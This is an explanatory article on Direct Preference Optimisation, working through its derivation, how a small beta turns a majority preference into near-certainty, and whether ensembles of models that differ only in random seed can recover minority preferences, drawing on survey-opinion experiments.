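# Direct Preference Optimisation and its ensembles: do independently seeded models cover more human preferences than one model?

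## Preference data, random seeds and the meanings of coverage

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a model to predict human choices, then uses it to train the language model to produce responses people would choose. In their standard form, both methods produce a single model. But people's preferences differ, and a model that suits the majority may serve a minority poorly.

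One possible remedy is to train several DPO models as a seeded ensemble. The models share their training data and settings and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Whether such an ensemble covers more human preferences than one model depends on how much changing the seed can affect the trained model, and on what it means to cover a preference.

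### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant what to tell a friend who wants an opinion on her first novel, which the user found dull. Answer A advises praising the parts that work and suggesting one change. Answer B advises saying outright that the book is dull. A person reads both answers and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and a record of which one the person picked form a preference pair. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, those shares are the preference distribution for this prompt.

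Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF contains pairs of responses compared by crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful response in one part of the dataset and the more harmful in the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues describe its collection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, dropped those in which the worker had only the weakest preference, and weighted the rest equally. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the team first looked. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. Data of this kind therefore contains plenty of disagreement, but the proportion of workers holding each preference reflects a small group and may not match the wider public.

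Most methods turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a number r, the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give an even split, since σ(0) = 1/2. For 80% to prefer A, A's reward must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

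RLHF usually starts from a model that has had supervised training on good examples, and it has two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, often a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns one number. They minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. For the question about the novel, this average is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), where d is the reward gap. It is lowest at d = ln 4, where σ(d) = 0.8, so the reward model can record the 80–20 split accurately.

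Preference data does not record who chose which response. If each person judges one pair, a population in which four people in five always choose A produces the same data as one in which every person chooses A four times in five. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved a general version of this for rewards that are linear in the features of a response. If each person makes only one choice between two responses, no number of people is enough to identify the mix of preferences. In their counterexample, half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

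In the second stage the language model itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes responses, and training pushes it towards those with high rewards. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the model that training starts from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Bai and colleagues observed the loss of accuracy when they split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores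 up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Beta also affects which policy is best for the question about the novel. If the reference model gives A and B half the time each, and the reward is 1.39 for A and zero for B, a policy that answers A 80% of the time has an average reward of 1.11 and a divergence of 0.19. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1.39 and a divergence of 0.69. The 80–20 policy scores higher when β = 1 (0.92 against 0.69), but the policy that always answers A scores higher when β = 0.1 (1.32 against 1.09), although the people behind the data are the same. DPO keeps this objective, including beta and the reference model, but replaces the two stages with one classification loss on the preference pairs.

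### What a random seed fixes

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is partly random. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) write in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that the seed affects fine-tuning by setting the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. Most parameters already have values from earlier training, so the seed sets starting values only for weights the developer adds.

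Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), is a common way to add trainable weights to a model. The base model stays frozen, and each adapted weight matrix W gains a correction UV, the product of two thin matrices (B and A in the original notation). V starts with random values and U with zeros, so the correction is initially zero and every seed begins as exactly the same model.

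The runs diverge at the first step. Let G be the gradient of the loss for the full matrix on the first batch, and η the step size. Under plain gradient descent, this step leaves V unchanged, because U is zero, and changes U by −ηGVᵀ. The model's weights then change by −ηGVᵀV, so a different random part of the gradient reaches the weights under each seed. Over many seeds, VᵀV averages to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average first step is proportional to −G. Seeds add variation around a direction determined by the data, the base model and the loss. That variation does not favour the 20% over the 80%. Later steps compound the differences, and this algebra does not show how far apart the finished models end up.

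The code also determines which random choices a seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which experimented on models that read both images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) but not the shuffling of the data. The three runs, each with a different seed, used the same examples in the same order, so their results probably varied less than if the seed had also controlled the shuffling.

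Changing the random seed does not change the preference pairs, the base model, the loss or beta. If 80% of the pairs favour A, every member of the ensemble trains on that same split. The seed can still visibly affect how a model behaves. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned models with three seeds each and tested them for 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is presented as a death rate. Some biases were near zero under one seed and much stronger under another, but the models' overall patterns of bias still grouped mainly by base model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports marked variance in accuracy across five seeds on several standard language tasks, with no seed best on all of them. Neither study trained models on preference pairs, so the differences they found between seeds may not correspond to differences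 in what people prefer.

LoRA greatly reduces the storage a seeded ensemble needs, although each member still needs its own training run. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 LoRA versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, would take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

### Mixture, routing and union

An ensemble's behaviour depends on how its members are used. The simplest rule draws each answer from a member picked at random. This makes the ensemble a mixture, whose probability of giving an answer is the average of its members' probabilities. If eight of ten members always answer A and two always answer B, the mixture answers A 80% of the time. If all ten answer A 95% of the time, so does the mixture, and its answers to this question are indistinguishable from a single member's.

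A mixture may also weight its members unequally. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution that the weights describe a population only if the members correspond to parts of it. Under equal weights, splitting one perspective between two members increases its influence even though nobody's views have changed. Members that differ only by seed don't correspond to any part of the population, so there is no obvious reason for their votes to split 80–20.

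Routing sends each user to one member of the ensemble. It can satisfy both camps in the dispute about the novel if some member favours B and the system can recognise the users who want B. Training with different seeds may produce such a member by luck, but it gives the system no information about which users want B.

A union contains everything that any member of the ensemble can produce. Adding a member never shrinks it, and it includes B if even one model sometimes answers B. To get an answer from the union, a user or another model still has to choose one of its items or combine them.

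*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that uses one pool of models in roughly these three ways. Six small models, trained on news and social media of different political leanings, each comment on a question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, pick the one that best fits a stated attribute, or answer once per comment and average the results with weights such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Summarising the comments improved coverage of the values relevant to a situation by 68.5% on average. The small models were deliberately trained on different text, whereas the members of a seeded ensemble share the same training data.

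### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage can mean the kinds of behaviour an ensemble produces, the share of people who get an answer they prefer, or how closely the ensemble's proportions match the population's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) drew a related distinction in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a steerable one faithfully adopts a perspective on request, and a distributionally pluralistic one gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Steering, like routing, is a way of serving people, and how many it serves depends on who asks and for what.

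The table applies the three meanings of coverage to four ensembles of ten models, all answering the question about the novel. The last column shows how many percentage points of the mixture's answers would have to move to match the 80–20 split.

| Ensemble | Kinds of answer in the union | People served by a random draw | People served by perfect routing | Distance of the mixture from 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
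| All ten always answer A | 1 of 2 | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
| Eight always answer A, two always B | 2 of 2 | 68% | 100% | 0 points |
| Five always answer A, five always B | 2 of 2 | 50% | 100% | 30 points |
| All ten answer A 99% of the time | 2 of 2 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 19 points |

When answers are drawn at random, the ensemble that matches the population exactly serves fewer people than the one that never says B. The draw does not depend on who is asking, so people who want A get it with probability 0.8 and people who want B get it with probability 0.2, and the share of people served is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Scoring ensembles by people served, without routing, therefore rewards the model that ignores the minority. Counting kinds of answer has the opposite weakness, because it gives full marks to the ten models in the last row even though a person who wants B sees it once in a hundred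 tries.

The number of kinds of answer also rises when a model produces answers that nobody wants. If one member advised pretending that the manuscript was lost in the post, the union would hold three kinds of answer but serve no one better. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage, the share of human-supported views that the system expresses, with validity, the share of the system's views that have human support. In this case coverage would be 2 out of 2 and validity 2 out of 3. Current models are far from full coverage on real questions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people in the United States about eight models' responses to 60 questions. The models' average scores for covering people's viewpoints were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

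Agreement in proportions can mislead as well. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the first of two options. A model that swaps the two groups' answers matches the whole population's 50–50 split perfectly but is 60 points off in each group. They also describe a group that splits 70–20–10 over three answers. A model that answers 70–30–0 is only 10 points away, yet it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

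*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) defines coverage for open-ended writing, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance, as the share of human responses that are close in meaning to at least one model output. For example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lasso cattle, lasso cows and steer, make a swing, and wear it as a belt. A model that suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash covers three of the four. This is a union measure, and sampling settings alone can change it substantially. On a task of this kind, raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average coverage of five models from 0.21 to 0.50. A fresh human sample of the same size reached 0.89. Pooling the outputs of different models brought diminishing gains, and the pool's coverage stayed below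 that of the human sample even though the pool held more responses.

The number of responses matters just as much in a comparison between an ensemble and one model. If every member answers B 5% of the time, a single answer from one model has a 5% chance of being B. In an ensemble of 28 models, one answer from each includes B at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. But 28 answers from one of those models include B with the same probability, so a larger union is evidence for the ensemble only if the single model was sampled as many times.

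## How DPO works, and what one model learns from people who disagree

Independently seeded models can only add coverage that a single DPO model lacks, and how much it lacks depends mainly on beta. DPO accurately fits the share of people who prefer each answer, but it does so using the model's log-probabilities multiplied by beta. So when beta is small, the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of people in the data prefer.

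### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, and ρ(y) the reference model's. The quantity that RLHF maximises, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, is then

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the policy that maximises this sum, which has a simple form:

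π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and dividing by the normaliser Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy scores higher, because the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where Z does not depend on the policy and the divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise.

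In the question about the dull novel, the rewards were 1.39 for the tactful answer A and zero for the blunt answer B, and the reference model gave each half the time. Since exp(1.39) is about 4, A is about four times as probable as B under π\* when β = 1, so π\* is the 80–20 policy.

For real text, nobody can compute π\* this way, because Z is a sum over everything the model could possibly write. DPO gets around the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

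r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the probability of the choice becomes

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − β log(π(l)/ρ(l)))

This expression contains only the policy and the reference model, with no separate reward model. The DPO loss is the average of −log P(w preferred to l) over all pairs in the data, the same loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model. For each pair, DPO adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens (the word pieces a model writes) in each response, once under the policy and once under the frozen reference model. Training needs only these four sums per pair, so the model does not have to write new responses, whereas in reinforcement learning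 it writes them throughout training.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a policy whose log-ratios reproduce it up to a constant for each prompt. These constants don't change the predicted choices or the best policy.

### What a training step does to each response

The quantity β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model. Let m be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A step of gradient descent on one pair moves the model's weights in the direction

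β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to those weights. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and σ(−m) sets how strongly. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so m is zero and the factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 for a pair that the model already orders correctly with a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this factor, the model could degenerate.

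If people disagree about a pair, their labels pull in opposite directions. In the 80–20 case, with m now measured in favour of A, the labels for A pull with total strength 0.8 σ(−m) and those for B with 0.2 σ(m). These strengths are equal at m = 1.39, the same gap that RLHF's reward model learns from these labels. At that point a single label for B pulls four times as hard as a single label for A, so the minority's labels affect training throughout.

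A response may also appear in many pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a training step then raises the response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts, and lowers it if it wins fewer.

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely. For example, the loss falls if the chosen response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one drops from 10% to 1%. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reviews earlier studies that found such drops in training.

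### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given distance from the reference model. It beat PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

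The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The third task was single-turn dialogue on HH-RLHF, where DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the test data. It roughly matched a method that uses much more compute, generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scores highest.

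These results made DPO a credible replacement for RLHF, but a win rate is weak evidence of how well a model serves people with minority preferences, because a model can raise it by pleasing the same majority more reliably. When human raters compared summaries from DPO and PPO, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time, and two raters agreed on only 65% of the comparisons.

### How beta turns 80–20 into near-certainty

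Training on the 80–20 labels converges when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1.39. Each implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, so at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must differ by 13.9. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the trained model makes A about a million times as probable as B.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general result. If a share p of people prefers response y to the only alternative, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO satisfies

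π(y) ∝ ρ(y) p^(1/β)

The loss is lowest when σ of the reward gap equals p, the share of people who prefer A, so exp(r(y)) is proportional to the share who prefer y. The optimal policy contains exp(r(y)/β), which raises that share to the power 1/β. If the reference probabilities are equal, the policy gives A with probability p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β)). For p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training usually raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100.

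| Share of people who prefer A | Policy at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Adding more options does not help the minority. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. Their formula, with p as the share of people who like a response best, extends to this case if a single reward function can describe everyone's choices. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the first option 99.996% of the time and the other three, which 45% of people chose, a combined 0.004% of the time.

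The formula gives a unique optimal policy that does not depend on the seed. If every member of a 28-model ensemble reached it at β = 0.1, each would give the blunt answer about once in a million times, and a set of 28 answers, one from each member, would include it about once in 37,000 attempts. Different seeds can therefore add coverage only to the extent that training stops short of the optimum or misses it in different ways.

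The reference model can soften the effect or make it worse. At β = 0.1, the two answers would end up equally likely if B were already a million times as probable as A under the reference model. Such odds are not unusual for two specific texts. If each of B's 100 tokens is 15% more probable than the corresponding token of A, B is about a million times as probable as A. But the same advice can be worded in many ways. If all wordings of A earn one reward and all wordings of B another, the formula applies to the total probability of each kind of advice, and the reference model is much less likely to favour one kind so heavily. Within each kind, the wordings keep their relative frequencies from before training. A DPO model can therefore phrase the majority's answer in many ways and still almost never give the minority's.

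Some concentration is intended. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Disagreement may also be error. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is probably random noise, and a policy that exaggerates the majority then works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes. Setting β to 1 would restore the mistakes along with the minority views. A faulty answer that 10% of people picked by accident would keep a 10% share against its rival. The loss treats careless labels and sincere minority views the same way, so a β small enough to suppress one also suppresses the other.

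Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model and also keeps its answers varied. Lowering β weakens both effects, so their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, controls them separately. In their tests on two multiple-choice benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model became much more overconfident after DPO training, as the formula predicts. Because the questions had factual answers, this is evidence that DPO concentrates probability in general, but not that it suppresses minority opinions.

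### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes a model that can represent any policy and is trained to convergence on many labels for each pair. Real training differs in ways that can make the concentration weaker, stronger or less predictable.

A pair often has only one label, as in HH-RLHF. The loss for that pair is −log σ(m), which keeps falling however large the margin m becomes, so the optimum gives the rejected response zero probability whatever β is. In practice, the gradient shrinks as the margin widens, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. How far the model has moved by then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

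When each prompt has only one label, the model can learn the minority's answer on some prompts. Suppose the data contains 100 questions like the one about the novel, each labelled by one random member of the 80–20 population. About 20 of the labels would favour bluntness. A model that memorised each prompt separately would learn to be blunt on those 20 and tactful on the other 80, whereas a model that treated all the prompts alike would see one question with an 80–20 split, and the formula would apply again. Large language models do some of both, so a trained model may give the minority's answer on certain training prompts and the majority's on nearly all new ones.

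Some responses never appear in the data. Pan and colleagues proved that a step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, however good it is. This holds exactly only if each response's probability can change independently. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so training on one pair also shifts the probabilities of similar responses, and no label corrects those shifts. If a view appears in no candidate response, the model's probability of expressing it therefore depends on the reference model and on chance generalisation. If a view appears only in rejected responses, training on each pair that contains it pushes its probability down. This happens to the minority's answer whenever developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's verdict.

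Pan and colleagues also derive an optimum that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Let W(y) be how often y appears among the chosen responses and L(y) how often it appears among the rejected ones. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to ρ(y) × (W(y)/L(y))^(1/β). If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this reduces to W(y), and the trained model copies the mix of chosen responses, including minority views. The result assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent. They are not independent in the question about the novel, because choosing A always means rejecting B. Applying the formula there anyway would give odds of 16^(1/β) to 1 instead of 4^(1/β) to 1. The assumption is more plausible for datasets with many different responses to each prompt. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen responses consistently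 improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that the DPO derivation assumes the model can produce any set of probabilities, whereas a real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the true rewards, DPO finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Two datasets from the same population can then produce different policies merely because they contain different pairs.

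Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first more likely only by making the second less likely. At the start, θ = 0 and each response has probability 1/3. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases θ because people prefer the first. This makes the second response less likely, even though people like it best. At β = 10, where the model moves only a little, the probabilities become 37%, 30% and 33%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. At β = 0.1, the first response gets 99.995% and the second about two in a billion. If almost all comparisons were between the first two responses, θ would fall instead and the second response would become more likely.

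This failure occurs even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and every member of a seeded ensemble would be prone to it. How much it matters in large models is less certain. Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable offset for each training response, so that fitting the data no longer depends on the model's parameters alone. On a set of difficult exam questions, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 46.6% with ordinary DPO to 52.0%. The gain is consistent with their theory, but the offsets may also have helped in other ways, such as by absorbing mistaken labels.

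### A controlled test with survey opinions

Measuring how a split in the data carries over into a model requires data with a known split. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built such data from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

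The researchers used half of the questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, and tested these "covered" questions in their original wording. They used the other half, the "uncovered" questions, only for testing. Every pair in the DPO data consisted of the two groups' most common answers. The researchers varied how often each group's answer was the chosen one, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and kept the prompts and the number of examples the same.

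They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and one stopped there. The others continued with DPO at β = 0.1, with GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers), or with both in either order. Every stage before the last used a 50–50 mixture, so that most models entered the final stage without a strong lean towards either group.

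The main measure is the agreement score, which is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one group or the other. Amplification is how far this score overshoots the group's share of the training data. If 60% of the labels are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats on 75% of the questions, amplification is 15 points. The table averages it over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. The highest possible average is 25 points, because the score cannot exceed 100%. The last column gives the models' average confidence in their answers to covered questions after training on the 50–50 mixture, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty).

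| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after a 50–50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. The exception was Qwen3 on education when DPO came after GRPO. On party, Llama's agreement score was 75% after DPO with 60% Democratic labels and 24% after DPO with 40%. At β = 0.1, the formula turns a 60–40 split into 98–2 on every question, so the trained models moved in the predicted direction but less far than the formula predicts. The pattern also held with other random seeds, with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and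 with five times as many general exam questions mixed in.

The agreement score exaggerates amplification because it counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that exactly reproduced a 60–40 split on every question would score 100%, since the 60% answer would always be its most probable. This probably explains why SFT, whose loss is lowest when a model copies the proportions in its data, scores almost as high as DPO. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full answer distributions. Amplification remained but was smaller on all five paths, with the largest drop after SFT. Their second score can also reach its maximum early. If one group splits 60–40 and the other 40–60, a model that answers 60–40 already counts as agreeing completely with the first group.

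The confidence scores show DPO's effect more clearly. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 79–21, and 0.7 to about 95–5. So after training on balanced data, the SFT models still gave both answers a real chance, while the DPO models had largely settled on one answer per question. The formula suggests a reason. Each question had 25 rewordings, so its labels could not split evenly. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, a 13–12 split becomes 69–31, and a 15–10 split becomes 98–2. These chance imbalances favour one group on some questions and the other group on others, so the agreement score can stay near 50% even though the model nearly always gives the same answer to any particular question.

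The paths that ended in GRPO amplified least, but this does not mean they represented both groups well. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO learns little once most of a model's sampled answers agree, because their rewards then hardly differ. DPO makes a model confident, so GRPO has less to work with afterwards. Their figures fit this account, with confidence staying above 0.85 at every mixture after DPO and then GRPO. Amplification on this path was probably low because the model had almost stopped changing, not because it had learned the right proportions.

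In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning in the SFT and DPO examples to support the assigned answer. Agreement scores now rose roughly in line with the group's share of the data, and amplification turned negative on the two paths that ended in DPO. But the models' confidence in their final answers was close to 1 at every mixture. Each model wrote only its most likely chain of reasoning, so the result does not show how often a different chain would have led the same model to the other group's answer.

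On uncovered questions, average amplification was negative on all five paths. The models still leaned towards the group with more labels, but less strongly than the data did, and the lean stopped growing once the mixture was more lopsided than about 70–30. The lean was weakest for education, where amplification was between −9 and −22 points. DPO therefore seems to exaggerate the majority most on questions that closely resemble the training data. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, which indicates that the models had partly learned to prefer high or low option numbers. That preference would carry over to new questions whatever their content, so some of what carried over may not have been opinion.

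Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training removes a model's existing political lean. They first trained Llama models with SFT on different party mixtures. A second round of SFT, on a mixture between 40–60 and 60–40, was enough to bring any of them back to equal agreement with the two parties. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to where they had started, as the formula implies, because a 50–50 split multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor. A model that had started entirely on the Republican side reached rough balance only when 70% of the DPO labels were Democratic, a split that multiplies the odds of a Democratic response by about 4,800 at β = 0.1. The members of a seeded ensemble all start from the same reference model, so any lean it has will tend to persist in all of them.

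## What changes when only the random seed changes

The members of a seeded ensemble are trained with the same loss on the same dataset. If they all reached the same optimum, sampling an answer from a random member would be no different from sampling from any one of them. Seeds can change behaviour only if runs miss the optimum in different ways, or if several policies fit the data equally well and the seed determines which one a run reaches.

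### How much noise the minority would need

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, and a share p of people prefer A. At the optimum, DPO raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.1 the model's log-odds of A over B are ten times ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose also that each seed adds a random amount to these log-odds, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A typical run then multiplies or divides the odds by up to about 2.7. The table gives the share of answers that are B, the minority's choice.

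| People who prefer A and B | One model at the optimum | Average over many seeds | The member of 28 most favourable to B (typical value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 60–40 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 52–48 | 31% | 34% | 77% |

The noise increases B's average share slightly, because a shift towards B raises that share more than an equal shift towards A lowers it. When preferences split 80–20, the gain has no practical value. At 52–48, about one member in five favours B, so a system that could identify the users who want B could send them to one of those members. Seed variation of this kind helps most when people are almost evenly split, but in that case a single model already gives the minority's answer fairly often.

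For the mixture to give B 20% of the time in the 80–20 case, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 16 in the log-odds, or 1.6 in the gap between the implicit rewards. The same amount of noise would also bring the mixture within about a percentage point of 60–40 and 52–48. This is because the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise of a similar size, with a standard deviation of 1.8, to the reward gap whenever someone makes a choice.

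Nothing in training sets the noise at the level that a 20% minority would need, and a model that had learned its data could hardly be so noisy on it. On 80–20 pairs, the average loss is 0.50 at the optimum and 0.69 before training. A run whose reward gap was off by 1.6 would have a loss of 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the direction, so it would fit these pairs about as badly as the untrained model. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds raises the loss by less than 0.001. Training to a low loss therefore allows the small amounts of noise in the table but rules out the amount needed for a 20% minority. This limit does not apply on prompts unlike the training data.

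Unlike changing the seed, resampling the data for each member can change which answer has the most labels. If each member is trained on its own 100 labels from a 52–48 population, about 31% of the members get a majority for B. From an 80–20 population, practically none do. With fewer labels per member, the minority answer is more likely to get a majority, and if each member learned from one randomly chosen person in the 80–20 population, a fifth of the members would learn to give B. But many preference datasets have only one label per prompt. Resampling such a dataset can drop or repeat a pair but never reverse it, so it can't recover a minority view that the one label missed.

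### What the preference pairs leave open

The optimum is unique only if the comparisons connect all the responses. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that the model has to learn two probabilities for each pair from a single equation, which constrains only their ratio.

Suppose the pairs about the dull novel compare only A and B, and a third answer, C, advises asking the friend what kind of feedback she wants. A policy that gives A 90% of the time and C 10% has the same DPO loss as one that gives A 10% and C 90%, provided A is a million times as probable as B in both. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) describes how training can drift between such policies. Once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one, both probabilities can fall because the model forgets what it learned earlier, and the loss does nothing to raise them again.

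The seed can affect how far this drift goes and which responses gain the lost probability. One member might often suggest C while another hardly ever does, which would widen the range of behaviour across the ensemble. That would serve more people only if some of them wanted C, and no label in the data shows whether anyone does. People who want B gain nothing, because every member learns the same odds of B against A from the data.

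### Deep ensembles and the shared starting point

The case for seeded ensembles comes from earlier work on networks trained from scratch. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended training about five networks on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and data order, and averaging their predicted probabilities. They wanted to know when a network's prediction was unreliable. In a small demonstration, they fitted networks to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve. Combining the networks improved the uncertainty estimates, especially far from those points.

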